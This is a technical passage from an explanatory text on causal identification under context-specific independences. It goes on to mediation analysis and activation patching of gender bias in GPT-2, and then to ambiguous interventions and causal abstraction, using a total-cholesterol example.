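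1. Choose a context-partition of the observed variables other than the treatments and outcomes.
2. For each context s in it, run ID-CSI on P(y, s | do(x)).
3. If every run returns a formula, return the sum of the formulas. Otherwise try another partition, and report failure when none is left.

A context fixes the values of some variables. A context-partition is a set of contexts such that every possible combination of values fits exactly one of them. For example, {short, long} is a context-partition if those are the only lengths. Without a state constraint, we could not tell whether a set of contexts covers every possible combination.

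The contexts need not all mention the same variables. In one example, A and B have two values each, and the goal is to find how E affects G. A matters only because it determines which variables influence F, and F influences G only when B has its second value. Three contexts are therefore enough. One covers the first value of B, whatever the value of A, and the other two combine the second value of B with each value of A.

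Step 2 requires the joint probability of y and s because the treatment may change how often a context occurs. Tikka, Hyttinen and Karvanen (2019) prove in *Identifying Causal Effects via Context-specific Independence Relations* that an effect can be unidentifiable even when it is identifiable within every context. Suppose that X affects Y only through S, and that X and S have a hidden common cause. For each value of S, the rate of Y is P(y | s). But the records don't show how often each value of S would occur if someone set X, so the weights needed to average these rates are unknown.

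That difficulty disappears when the contexts consist of observed variables that have no causes in the graph. *Causal Effect Identification with Context-specific Independence Relations of Control Variables* (Mokhtarian, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2022) proves that in this setting an effect is identifiable if and only if it is identifiable separately for every combination of those variables' values. Flight length in the first model is such a variable, so the paper's method covers that model, but it does not cover the second, where one independence depends on the value of the treatment.

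ID-CSI-STATE can also test whether an effect is identifiable for every value of the treatments and outcomes. It tries every listed value of those that have a state constraint, and only one value of each of the others, which must not appear in the context of any independence. Chen and Darwiche prove that if the effect is identifiable for all combinations of these test values, it is identifiable for every value.

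### What the search costs

Given only a graph, the ID algorithm can determine whether an effect is identifiable, and the number of steps it needs grows polynomially with the number of variables. Tikka and colleagues prove that context-specific independences make the problem NP-hard, even if all variables are binary. They prove this by translating 3-SAT, a standard hard problem about whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of logical clauses, into the problem of deciding whether an effect is unidentifiable. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

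They therefore wrote a search program, DOSEARCH, for binary variables. It starts from the distribution of the records and applies eight rules, which include the do-calculus as a special case, to derive new probabilities until it reaches the desired effect. It expands the most promising expressions first. Any formula it returns is correct, but failing to find one does not prove that the effect is unidentifiable. The search has to check many independences, each check is a hard problem, and any two expressions it has derived may combine into a third.

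ID-CSI and ID-CSI-STATE work with c-components instead, but they can also take exponential time. Ten binary variables have 1,024 combinations of values, and there are far more ways to group these into contexts. (If the number of contexts in the independences stays below a fixed limit, the time for ID-CSI grows only with the cube of the number of variables.) Chen and Darwiche therefore add heuristics that make a single choice wherever the full algorithms would try every option. To build a context-partition, the heuristic goes through the variables from effects back to causes and splits on a variable only if every one of its values appears in the context of some independence that still matters. In the first flight model, it would split on flight length, because one independence applies to short flights and the other to long ones. It would not split if medium flights were also possible, because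 neither independence applies to them.

### How many effects become identifiable

Chen and Darwiche tested the heuristic versions on random graphs of 6 to 50 variables, with 200 graphs for each setting. No variable had more than five parents. Of the variables, 70% were observed, 20% were treatments and 20% were outcomes. Each link between a parent and a child received a context-specific independence with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The state constraint, where they used one, was that every observed variable is binary. For graphs with 50 variables, the methods identified the following numbers of effects out of 200:

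| Density of independences | Graph alone | Independences: whole variable | Independences: single values | With state constraints: whole variable | With state constraints: single values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15 | 15 | 19 | 15 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 19 | 31 | 19 | 33 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 20 | 37 | 25 | 41 |

As the density rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the gap between whole-variable and single-value effects grows from 4 to 16 with state constraints and from 4 to 17 without them, so most of the growth comes from the independences. A state constraint can separate the two levels, as it does for low-cost and high-cost flights, but at the highest density it more often narrowed the gap by helping whole-variable effects slightly more than single-value effects.

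These counts are lower bounds. Chen and Darwiche prove that any formula their algorithms return is correct, but not that the algorithms find every identifiable effect, and the heuristics may miss more. Some of the gap could therefore come from identifiable whole-variable effects that the algorithm missed. The independences were also random, so the figures are weak evidence of how often real problems have useful ones.

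The comparison with DOSEARCH covers whole-variable effects in binary graphs, with a limit of five minutes per run. At six variables and a density of 0.8, DOSEARCH finished every run and identified 174 effects, while the heuristic version of ID-CSI-STATE identified 175, so DOSEARCH can miss an identifiable effect even when it finishes. At twelve variables and the same density, DOSEARCH finished only 127 of the 200 runs and identified 79 effects, averaging 152 seconds per run. The heuristic version finished all 200 and identified 121, averaging about 0.01 seconds. From 15 variables upwards, DOSEARCH timed out on most runs. The heuristic version's slowest average was about four seconds, at 50 variables.

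Mokhtarian and colleagues also found DOSEARCH slow, sometimes taking 30 minutes on a graph of ten variables. Their method took about 0.02 seconds on graphs of 100 variables, but it solves the narrower problem in which only observed variables without causes define the contexts.

### When a constraint is wrong

Every guarantee in this area assumes that the constraints are true. The user supplies them to the algorithms, and a false constraint can produce a formula that looks as good as a correct one.

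Tikka and colleagues discuss a graph with the same arrows as the first flight model and a slightly different pair of independences. In the terms of that model, the country still has no effect on X on short flights. But on long flights it is X that has no effect on Y, while the country still does. The correct formula is then

P(y | do(x)) = P(short) P(y | x, short) + P(long) P(y | long).

In the invented records above, the rate of Y=1 among all long flights is 0.5. Setting X to 1 therefore gives 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.38, and setting it to 0 gives 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32. The effect is 6 percentage points instead of 14. Both sets of assumptions fit the records perfectly. On long flights, X could cause the difference between 0.6 and 0.4, or the difference could arise because countries where X=1 is common also have a higher rate of Y. An investigator who assumes the wrong one of the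 two independences for long flights will get an estimate more than double or less than half the true effect, and more records will not reveal the mistake.

The state constraint in this example is easier to check because flight length is observed. Under positivity, any third length would eventually appear in the records. The investigator could also make the list of lengths complete by definition, by counting every flight that is not short as long. But then the independence assumed for long flights would have to hold for medium ones too, so the doubt would shift to that assumption. If a state constraint concerns a hidden variable, the investigator cannot check it directly against the records in this way.

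Some context-specific independences can be learned from data. Mokhtarian and colleagues give conditions under which a test on the records will detect that an arrow vanishes in a particular context. The context must consist of observed variables without causes, both ends of the arrow must be observed, and conditioning on observed variables must be enough to make the two ends independent once the arrow is gone. None of the five independences in Chen and Darwiche's two flight models meets these conditions. Four concern the influence of a hidden variable. The fifth, that A does not affect Y when it snows, concerns two observed variables, but U₂ influences both, so they can remain correlated when it snows. An investigator would have to justify all five from knowledge of how airlines operate.

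## Gender bias in GPT-2: effects that pass through a network's internal states

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, gives "she" a much higher probability than "he" as the next word after "The nurse said that". In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) asked which of the network's internal states carry this association from the input to the output.

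In the earlier cases, the functions that connect smoking to tar and the weather to delays were unknown. GPT-2's weights specify all of its functions, so the effect of an activation is easier to determine than the effect of tar, but only if researchers can rerun the network.

### A network as a causal model

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write a network with L layers as

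a⁽⁰⁾ = x, a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) for l = 1, …, L, and y = a⁽ᴸ⁾.

Here x is the input, a⁽ˡ⁾ the activations at layer l, and y the output, which for a language model is a probability for each possible next word. These equations already form a structural causal model. Training has fixed the functions, so only the input varies from one run to the next. (If a program then draws the next word at random, the draw is a background factor, and reusing the random seed keeps it the same.)

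The investigator can choose how finely to divide the network. Vig and colleagues worked with neurons, which are single numbers within a layer, and with attention heads, which control how much the network draws on each earlier word when it processes the current one. To carry out do(h) on any such state, they overwrite it with h and let the network compute everything that comes after it. Averaging the output over a set of prompts u gives the effect for that set:

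P(y | do(h)) = Σᵤ P(u) P(y | u, do(h)).

Each term on the right is the result of one run. We need to estimate only the average, and only if the set is too large to run in full.

### Why recorded runs are not enough

A log of a network's inputs, activations and outputs doesn't always show whether a neuron affects the output. For example, suppose a network has an input X, which is 0 or 1, a neuron H that copies X, and an output Y. The log is the same whether Y copies H or copies X directly, because X, H and Y are always equal. But if someone sets H to 1 when X is 0, Y is 1 if it copies H and 0 if it copies X.

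Adjusting for the input doesn't work here, even though the input satisfies the back-door criterion. The adjustment formula includes P(y | X=0, H=1), which is undefined because X=0 and H=1 never occur together. Positivity fails like this in every deterministic network, because the same input always produces the same activations.

The log still determines some effects. If each layer depends only on the one before it, then setting a whole layer to the values it had for another prompt must produce that prompt's output, because the later layers receive no other input. The log does not determine the effect of setting a single neuron while leaving the rest of its layer unchanged, unless another prompt produces the same combination of values in that layer.

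In *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (2024), Chen and Darwiche study how determinism affects identification in causal graphs generally, without discussing neural networks. They call a variable functional if its direct causes fully determine its value, whether or not the investigator knows how. For example, a country determines its legal driving age, even if the investigator doesn't know the age in any country.

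Determinism can conflict with the positivity assumptions that identification needs. Chen and Darwiche prove that if a treatment can influence an outcome without going through another treatment, the effect is identifiable only if the assumptions guarantee that every value of the first treatment sometimes occurs. In the invented network, the neuron takes both of its values, but the effect still can't be identified because each value occurs with only one input.

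Determinism can also make an effect identifiable. In one of their examples, a hidden variable B influences both X and Y, X influences Y, and B depends only on an observed variable A. The effect of X on Y is normally unidentifiable, because B is a hidden common cause. But if B is functional, all cases with the same A also have the same B. Adjusting for A then holds B fixed, although nobody has measured B or knows the function:

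P(y | do(x)) = Σₐ P(a) P(y | a, x).

Chen and Darwiche find such cases by deleting each hidden functional variable from the graph, drawing an arrow from each of its direct causes to each of its direct effects, and running the ID algorithm on the resulting graph. *Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2024) shows that an investigator can combine this step with context-specific independences.

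These results assume that the investigator knows only that a function exists. Someone with a network's weights knows the function itself and can produce the missing case by running the network with X=0 and H=1.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis studies how much of an input's influence normally passes through an intermediate variable, such as an activation. We can't determine this from the effect of setting the activation alone. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first presented in 2001) uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which also affects their recovery. The drug (X) therefore affects recovery (Y) both directly and through aspirin (M), the mediator.

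One way to isolate the direct effect is to give everyone the same dose of aspirin and compare treated with untreated patients. Pearl calls the result a controlled direct effect, and it may depend on the aspirin dose. A manufacturer that wants to remove the headaches needs to measure a different effect, because without them each patient would take the same amount of aspirin as they would without the treatment.

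Let M(x) be the aspirin a patient would take under treatment x, and let Y(x, m) be the outcome under treatment x and aspirin m. Y(x) is the outcome when aspirin follows its usual course. Then

- the total effect is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)];
- the natural direct effect is E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)]; and
- the natural indirect effect is E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0)].

We measure the direct effect by giving patients the drug while keeping each one's aspirin dose at what it would have been without the drug. We measure the indirect effect by withholding the drug but giving each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it.

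If the assumptions discussed below hold, data from a trial that randomises the drug determine both effects through the mediation formula:

P(Y(x, M(x′)) = y) = Σₘ P(y | x, m) P(m | x′).

Suppose 20% of untreated patients and 60% of treated patients take aspirin, with these invented recovery rates:

| | No aspirin | Aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Treated | 0.5 | 0.8 |

32% of untreated and 68% of treated patients recover, so the total effect is 36 percentage points. If patients took the drug but had the aspirin levels of untreated patients, the rate would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56, a direct effect of 24 points. If they had the aspirin levels of treated patients but didn't take the drug, it would be 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.36, an indirect effect of 4 points. These add up to 28 points, and the other 8 come from the drug working better with aspirin. *Graphical models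 for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) defines the indirect effect as E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, M(0))], which includes those 8 points, so the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total.

### Why trials on people cannot settle these effects

Nobody can observe Y(1, M(0)). To learn how much aspirin a patient takes without the drug, we have to withhold the drug, and then we cannot see how the same patient responds to it. Pearl notes that observing both would require testing the same people twice, which is rarely feasible.

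Two invented models show what is missing. In both, a fair coin determines whether each patient would take aspirin without the drug, and a second, independent coin determines whether the patient would take it with the drug. No untreated patient recovers. In the first model, half of the treated patients recover, regardless of aspirin. In the second, a treated patient recovers only if their aspirin intake is the same as it would have been without the drug.

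In both models, half of the treated patients recover, with or without aspirin, whether a trial assigns only the drug or both the drug and aspirin. But if every treated patient took the same amount of aspirin as they would have taken without the drug, half would recover in the first model and all would recover in the second. The natural direct effect is therefore 0.5 in the first model and 1 in the second, but the mediation formula gives 0.5 for both.

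The formula is valid only if Y(x, m) is independent of M(x′). Steen and Vansteelandt call this a cross-world assumption, because it relates what would happen to a patient under the drug to what the same patient would do without it. They stress that no study design can verify it. Structural causal models imply the assumption if their background factors are independent of one another, so they rule out the second model. Other kinds of causal model assume only independences that an experiment could in principle test, so they allow both.

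Another response is to change the question so that an experiment can answer it. Suppose one ingredient of the drug causes the headaches and another treats the disease. The natural direct effect is then the effect of giving only the ingredient that treats the disease, provided that this ingredient does not affect aspirin use and the other affects recovery only through aspirin. A trial of this reformulated drug would distinguish the two models, because all of its patients would recover under the second model. Statisticians call such ingredients separable treatments.

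*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) generalises this by expanding the graph so that each arrow out of the treatment has its own copy of the treatment. Setting the copies to different values is an edge intervention, since it changes the treatment value passed along one arrow but not another. Pearl had considered adding such variables to the model, but he called this unnatural and presented his definitions as a way to avoid it. His definitions allow him to define the effect of a drug that nobody knows how to split, but the assumption behind the estimate then remains untestable.

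### The recanting witness

Some effects cannot be identified even with the cross-world assumption. Steen and Vansteelandt discuss a trial in which researchers invited 1,249 unemployed people to workshops on job-search skills and sent 552 others a booklet. The workshops (A) may have improved the participants' confidence (L), their chances of finding work (M) and their mental health (Y). Confidence may affect employment and mental health, and employment may affect mental health.

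Four paths lead from the workshops (A) to mental health (Y). *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) reports that, under the usual assumptions, the effects along A → Y and A → M → Y are identifiable. The combined effect of the two paths through confidence (L) is also identifiable, but the separate effects along A → L → Y and A → L → M → Y are not.

To isolate the effect along A → L → M → Y, we would have to let the workshops change the confidence that influences employment while keeping the confidence that directly influences mental health at its level without the workshops. The same person's confidence would need two values at once. Researchers call such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness who gives two incompatible accounts. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) states that, in graphs without hidden common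 causes, a path-specific effect is identifiable if and only if it has no recanting witness.

In two invented models, half the people are confident with or without the workshops. The workshops change nobody's confidence in the first model and reverse everyone's in the second. In both models, people find work exactly when they are confident, and they become depressed only if their employment and confidence don't match. Setting any of these variables has the same results in both models. But along the path through employment, the workshops have no effect in the first model and would make everyone depressed in the second.

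According to *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026), when the investigator has measured L, even the effect along the path A → M → Y is identifiable only under positivity, no hidden confounding between specified pairs of variables, and a cross-world independence.

None of these problems arises in a network whose weights are available. Researchers can run it once on "The nurse said that" and once on "The man said that", and store every activation from both runs. They can then compute a later activation using the value of L from one run, while passing the value of L from the other run directly to the output. Edge interventions are also routine in a network. These capabilities matter because an activation in a language model usually affects the output along many paths, so recanting witnesses are common.

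### Changing "nurse" to "man"

Vig and colleagues measure gender bias as the ratio of two probabilities. For a prompt u with a profession stereotypically associated with women,

y(u) = P("he" | u) / P("she" | u).

After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of this intervention is defined as the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. For a profession stereotypically associated with men, such as doctor, the ratio is "she" to "he", and the intervention replaces the profession with "woman".

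This total effect measures more than bias. A model with no bias about nurses would have a ratio of 1 for the original prompt, but it would still predict "he" after "man". If its ratio for "man" were also 13.1, its total effect would be 12.1.

To measure the direct and indirect effects through a neuron, they use Pearl's definitions, again with proportional changes:

1. Run the network on the original prompt and store the neuron's value.
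2. Run it on the changed prompt and store the value there.
3. For the indirect effect, run the original prompt again with the neuron set to its value from step 2.
4. For the direct effect, run the changed prompt again with the neuron set to its value from step 1.

They applied this to 2,873 prompts that combine 17 templates with 169 professions. To study attention heads, they used harder sentences from two existing datasets, Winobias and Winogender. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which could continue with "was caring" if "she" is the nurse or "was screaming" if "she" is the farmer. Here the intervention changes "she" to "he". They tested five sizes of GPT-2, and ran some of the experiments on five other language models.

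| GPT-2 version | Parameters (millions) | Winobias: total effect | Professions: total effect | Professions: sum of single-neuron indirect effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distil | 82 | 0.12 | 130.9 | 6.8 |
| Small | 117 | 0.25 | 112.3 | 4.0 |
| Medium | 345 | 0.77 | 116.0 | 3.5 |
| Large | 774 | 0.75 | 96.9 | 2.1 |
| XL | 1,558 | 1.05 | 225.2 | 2.9 |

A version of GPT-2 small with random weights had total effects of only 0.07 on Winobias and 0.12 on the professions, so the effects come from training. They mostly grow with model size on Winobias but don't follow it closely on the professions, although the largest model has by far the largest effect there. The effects also vary widely among professions. In GPT-2 small, the mean effect was 129 for professions stereotyped as female and 15 for those stereotyped as male.

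In GPT-2 small, the attention heads' indirect effects on Winobias were concentrated in the middle layers. Changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and the first six heads the selection procedure picked were in layers 4 and 5. In all but the smallest version of GPT-2, the heads together accounted for more than half of the effect. A network with random weights did not show the same pattern.

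The neurons with the largest indirect effects were in the word embeddings (the numbers that represent each word when it enters the network) and the first hidden layer. Changing about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of changing all of them. The embeddings' effect is large partly because of the method. Replacing every number in the embedding of "nurse" with the corresponding number for "man" is the same as changing the word, so the indirect effect through the whole embedding must equal the total effect. The smaller rise in effect that Vig and colleagues found in the middle layers is therefore more informative.

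They also concluded that neurons act synergistically, because changing all the neurons together has a far larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. But independent changes to a ratio multiply rather than add. A thousand neurons that each multiplied the ratio by 1.0047 would together multiply it by about 109, although their separate effects would sum to only 4.7. The gap in the table is therefore weak evidence that neurons interact. The attention heads fit this explanation, because their effects are small enough for sums and products to be similar, and their joint effect was within about 11% of the sum.

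Transformer-XL and XLNet, which also predict words in sequence, gave similar results for attention heads. Results were mixed for BERT and two related models, which fill in missing words. In the large version of BERT, whether the effect was concentrated in a few heads depended on how the researchers scored the possible continuations.

### Activation patching since 2020

Steps 3 and 4 replace an activation in one run with its value from another run, an operation researchers now call activation patching. Patching a value from the changed prompt into the original run measures an indirect effect, and patching a value from the original prompt into the changed run measures a direct effect. The replacement value can also come from elsewhere, such as an average over many prompts, and this choice can change the result.

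Several papers from 2026 apply the method to newer models and other kinds of gender bias. *It's How You Ask* (2026) studies pairs of prompts that make the same request but differ in linguistic features associated with women or men. Patching had the largest effects in layers 0 to 7, and classifiers trained on the activations detected the difference best at layer 5. The paper infers that the model uses what the classifiers detect. The overlap between the two results supports this, but both may also arise because early layers contain the changed words almost unprocessed. The paper measures effects with KL divergence, which shows how much the output probabilities change but not in which direction.

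*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) presents a method for reducing bias that computes each layer's natural direct and indirect effects using differences between probabilities instead of ratios. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) extends mediation analysis to several components at once, avoiding the assumption that their separate effects add up.

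*Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reverses the gender cues given to models that process images and text. It describes its results more cautiously, as changes in output under controlled replacement, not as natural causal pathways. It calculates the direct effect by subtracting the indirect effect from the total effect, which differs from Pearl's natural direct effect when the two routes interact. In the aspirin example, subtraction gives 32 points, while Pearl's definition gives 24.

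### Counterfactuals about activations and about concepts

Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal claim. Joshi and colleagues apply them to language models that refuse harmful requests:

- **Association:** certain activations tend to occur when the model refuses.
- **Intervention:** setting those activations to a given value changes how often the model refuses.
- **Counterfactual:** on this particular prompt, which the model answered, it would have refused if the activations had been different.

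Evidence from one level does not in general establish a claim at a higher level. For example, the two aspirin models give the same results under interventions but different nested counterfactuals. Joshi and colleagues place activation patching at the second level and say that counterfactual claims about models "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". Vig and colleagues, by contrast, point out that researchers can run the same sentence through a trained model under any intervention and observe the outcome.

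When a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", we can ask what it would have produced if its layer-5 activations had been those from "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's procedure for answering such counterfactual questions has three steps: infer the background factors from what happened, change the variable, and compute the result with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching carries out only the second step, because it lacks a structural model for the other two.

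For this question, the network itself is the structural model. The only background factors are the prompt, which the researcher already has, and any random draw of the output word. Running the network again on the same prompt with the layer-5 activations replaced completes all three steps and gives the counterfactual output for that prompt. Another researcher with the same weights can check the result.

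The same applies to the claim that a component was necessary for a particular output. Joshi and colleagues classify this claim as counterfactual and say that it requires a model of what to hold fixed. The researcher does have to decide whether later activations should respond to the change in the component or keep their original values. These choices define two different estimands, and the researcher can compute both by running the network.

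They are right that an average over many prompts does not establish what happens on any one of them, and that a result for one prompt may not generalise. They also examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the method supports. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, made the first classifications under human oversight, and seven language models then classified the claims independently. The proportion depends partly on how they rank methods, because they count a counterfactual reading of a patching result as going beyond the method even if the paper reports a run on that exact prompt.

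Their objection is much stronger for counterfactuals about concepts, such as what GPT-2 would have said if it had not associated nurses with women. No line of its code is labelled with that association, so a researcher must first decide which activations represent it and what values they would have without it. Patching in activations from "The man said that" does not settle this, because "man" differs from "nurse" in profession as well as gender. Changing "she" to "he" in the Winobias sentences isolates gender better, but it still changes a word in the prompt rather than what the network has learned about nurses. Rerunning the network does not supply the mapping from concepts to activations that the researcher needs.

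## Total cholesterol: a state that can be set in more than one way

A concept such as gender may correspond to many activations in a network, so there may be many ways to set it. Medicine has the same problem with variables that summarise several others. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) discusses total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol in the blood. In its example, LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. A diet changes the total by changing one or both of them, and different diets do so in different proportions. The paper calls manipulating a variable ambiguous if choosing its value does not fix the values of the underlying variables that have the effects.

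Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, use a simple rule for the risk of heart disease. Apart from random variation,

risk = 2 × LDL − HDL.

All of the following diets raise total cholesterol by 10:

| Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0 | +20 |
| 0 | +10 | −10 |
| +5 | +5 | +5 |
| +20 | −10 | +50 |

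*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) describes experiments that assigned patients to diets to raise or lower their total cholesterol. In some experiments higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease, and in others it increased heart disease.

### Why a graph with only the total does not help

Spirtes and Scheines also give a version in which LDL and HDL are each either low or high. The total is low if both are low, high if both are high, and otherwise medium. The probability of heart disease is:

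| | HDL low | HDL high |
|---|---|---|
| LDL low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| LDL high | 0.8 | 0.3 |

In the population, 40% of people have high LDL and, independently, 20% have high HDL, so 48% get heart disease. Setting everyone's total to medium could lower that to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on the diet used. A randomised trial would produce one figure for "medium total" and would not show how much that figure depended on the diet.

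Suppose an investigator draws a graph with a single arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease and no hidden common cause. The back-door criterion then requires no adjustment, so the investigator would estimate the effect of a medium total as the recorded rate of heart disease among people who have one, which is 61%. That estimate is correct only for a policy that gives people the two kinds of medium total in the same proportions as in the records.

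Adding LDL and HDL to the graph doesn't give do(total = medium) a useful meaning either. Both influence heart disease directly, and the total has no influence beyond theirs. Cutting the total off from its causes would mean changing a sum without changing either of its parts, which is impossible. If we applied the do operation anyway, the graph would predict no effect on heart disease.

A medium total cholesterol can have several different effects even in a single model whose functions are all known, because the total can be set in more than one way. This differs from the food supplement's effect, which was unidentifiable because two models fitted the records, though each model implied only one effect. A graphical criterion can only establish whether the data determine a given quantity, so the effect of a medium total must first be defined by specifying the manipulation, for example as high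 LDL with low HDL. The usual criteria then apply to LDL and HDL as they do to any other treatments.

The ambiguity in how total cholesterol is set matters for some outcomes but not others. In a second example, the probability of heart disease is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 for a low, medium or high total, regardless of which kind of cholesterol makes it up. Every way of setting the total to medium therefore leads to the same rate of heart disease, 30%. But the rate of another disease, which only HDL causes, still depends on how the total is set. It is 20% if HDL is low and 90% if HDL is high.

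The records can help distinguish the two examples if they include this other disease. In the first example, among people with a medium total, 36% of those with the other disease have heart disease, compared with 77% of those without it, because the other disease is a sign of high HDL. In the second example, both rates are 30%. Spirtes and Scheines conclude that in the second example the recorded rate of heart disease at each total can be used as the effect of setting that total, provided independences in the records are not coincidences. They had no general method for deciding when such an inference is safe.

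### Consistency between a detailed and a summary model

Rubenstein and colleagues make precise what it takes for a summary to support causal claims. They start from a detailed model, a summary model and a list of allowed interventions on the detailed one. A function τ converts each detailed state into a summary state, for example by adding LDL and HDL. A second function, ω, assigns each allowed intervention on the detailed model to an intervention on the summary model. The summary model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention i,

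τ(P_detailed(· | do(i))) = P_summary(· | do(ω(i))).

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe two ways to obtain a distribution over the summary variables after an intervention. One is to intervene in the detailed model and then summarise the result. The other is to translate the intervention and then carry it out in the summary model. If the two distributions always agree, the diagram of the two procedures commutes.

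ω must also meet two conditions. Every intervention on the summary model must correspond to at least one on the detailed model, so that it can be carried out. And if one detailed intervention extends another by setting further variables, its translation must extend the other's translation in the same way. This prevents, for instance, a system with no intervention from appearing in the summary as one with an intervention.

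Averages can pass this test. Suppose a firm spends W₁ and W₂ on advertising in two regions, and that its sales, apart from random variation, are

Z₁ = 3W₁ + W₂ and Z₂ = W₁ + 3W₂.

The summary model contains only average spending and average sales, with average sales equal to 4 times average spending. Take three ways of setting average spending to 5:

| Spending (W₁, W₂) | Sales (Z₁, Z₂) | Average sales |
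|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | (30, 10) | 20 |
| (0, 10) | (10, 30) | 20 |
| (5, 5) | (20, 20) | 20 |

The summary model also predicts 4 × 5 = 20. The predictions match because each unit of spending adds 4 to total sales, wherever the firm spends it. Rubenstein and colleagues prove this more generally for linear models in which every cause has the same summed effect on the outcomes, when interventions set all the causes, all the outcomes, or both.

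Total cholesterol fails as a summary of LDL and HDL. Setting LDL to 10 and HDL to 0 gives an average risk of 20, while setting LDL to 0 and HDL to 10 gives −10. Both interventions set the total to 10 and don't set the risk directly, so both should translate to do(total = 10). The summary model has only one distribution for do(total = 10), so it can't match both results.

Whether a summary passes also depends on which interventions are allowed. If every available diet raised LDL and HDL by equal amounts, total cholesterol would be a good summary, and each extra unit would add half a unit of risk. In an example from Beckers and Halpern, two advertisements influence 99 voters, who are divided into three groups. The number of votes in each group is a consistent summary as long as the only interventions are to run or drop an advertisement. If someone could also set the vote of voter 3, that intervention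 would have no clear counterpart in a model that contains only group totals.

A short list of interventions can make the test too easy. If the list contains only "do nothing", any summary model that reproduces the recorded distribution passes, even one with its arrows reversed. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a summary model that still passes after losing the causal link between two of its variables. Beckers and Halpern also point out that a convenient probability distribution can hide real differences between the models, and that an investigator who is free to choose ω can use it to hide differences between interventions.

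Their stricter definitions close these loopholes by requiring the two routes to agree for each setting of the background factors, not only on average, and by deriving the translation of interventions from τ. In constructive abstraction, the version they expect to be most useful, the detailed variables fall into separate groups and each group determines one summary variable. Research on neural networks uses this arrangement, with groups of activations as the detailed variables.

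### Which actions count as interventions?

The commuting condition compares two models, so it assumes we already know which real-world actions carry out the interventions in the detailed model. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that a natural way of identifying those actions is circular.

In the opening dialogue, Sofia believes that A causes B and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A becomes 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. When he tries again, A keeps its usual distribution, and she takes this as proof that she was right, even though she would have rejected any action that contradicted her.

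Her reply follows the mathematical definition of an intervention. Under that definition, an action counts as an intervention on certain variables if

1. it gives those variables the intended distribution, given their direct causes;
2. it does not change how any other variable depends on its direct causes; and
3. it creates no dependence that the graph rules out.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that an action meets these conditions exactly when it produces the distribution the model predicts. Therefore, no possible experiment can rule out any model that fits the observational data.

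In the cholesterol example, LDL and HDL vary independently and by equal amounts, and in the records each extra unit of total cholesterol goes with an extra half unit of risk. A model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease therefore predicts that raising the total by 10 adds 5 to the risk. A diet that raises the total by 10 through LDL alone adds 20. But the diet also changes how risk depends on the total, which violates the second condition. A defender of the model can therefore explain the discrepancy by saying that the diet intervened on heart disease as well as on cholesterol, but the same defense would also work for a model in which heart disease causes cholesterol.

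Small repairs to the definition don't avoid the problem. Jørgensen and colleagues list four reasonable requirements and prove that together they always lead back to the circular reading:

- An action that has the predicted results of an intervention counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the investigator has listed.
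- An action that creates a dependence the graph rules out does not count as an intervention.

The proof starts from the fact that, for any action that respects the graph, the model contains an intervention with exactly the same results, though it may have to set every variable at once. By the first requirement, the action counts as that intervention. By the third, we can add it to the list without changing anything else. By the second, the action then can't count as any intervention with different predicted results.

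They propose that investigators give up at least one requirement and state which actions they count as interventions. One option is to count only actions that cut variables off from their causes. Under the LDL diet, risk still varies with total cholesterol, so the diet is not an intervention on heart disease in this sense. It counts as an intervention on total cholesterol, and the increase of 20 instead of 5 refutes the model, even if the investigator doesn't know that LDL and HDL exist.

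Another option is to count an action as an intervention on the total whenever it changes the total as intended, whatever else it does. This definition also rules out the cholesterol model, but it can rule out accurate models too. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent and their sum determines X₃, apart from random variation. An action that sets both X₁ and X₂ would count as an intervention on X₁ alone, and a detailed model of all three variables would then wrongly predict that X₂ varies as usual. A summary model containing only the sum and X₃ would still make valid predictions under this definition.

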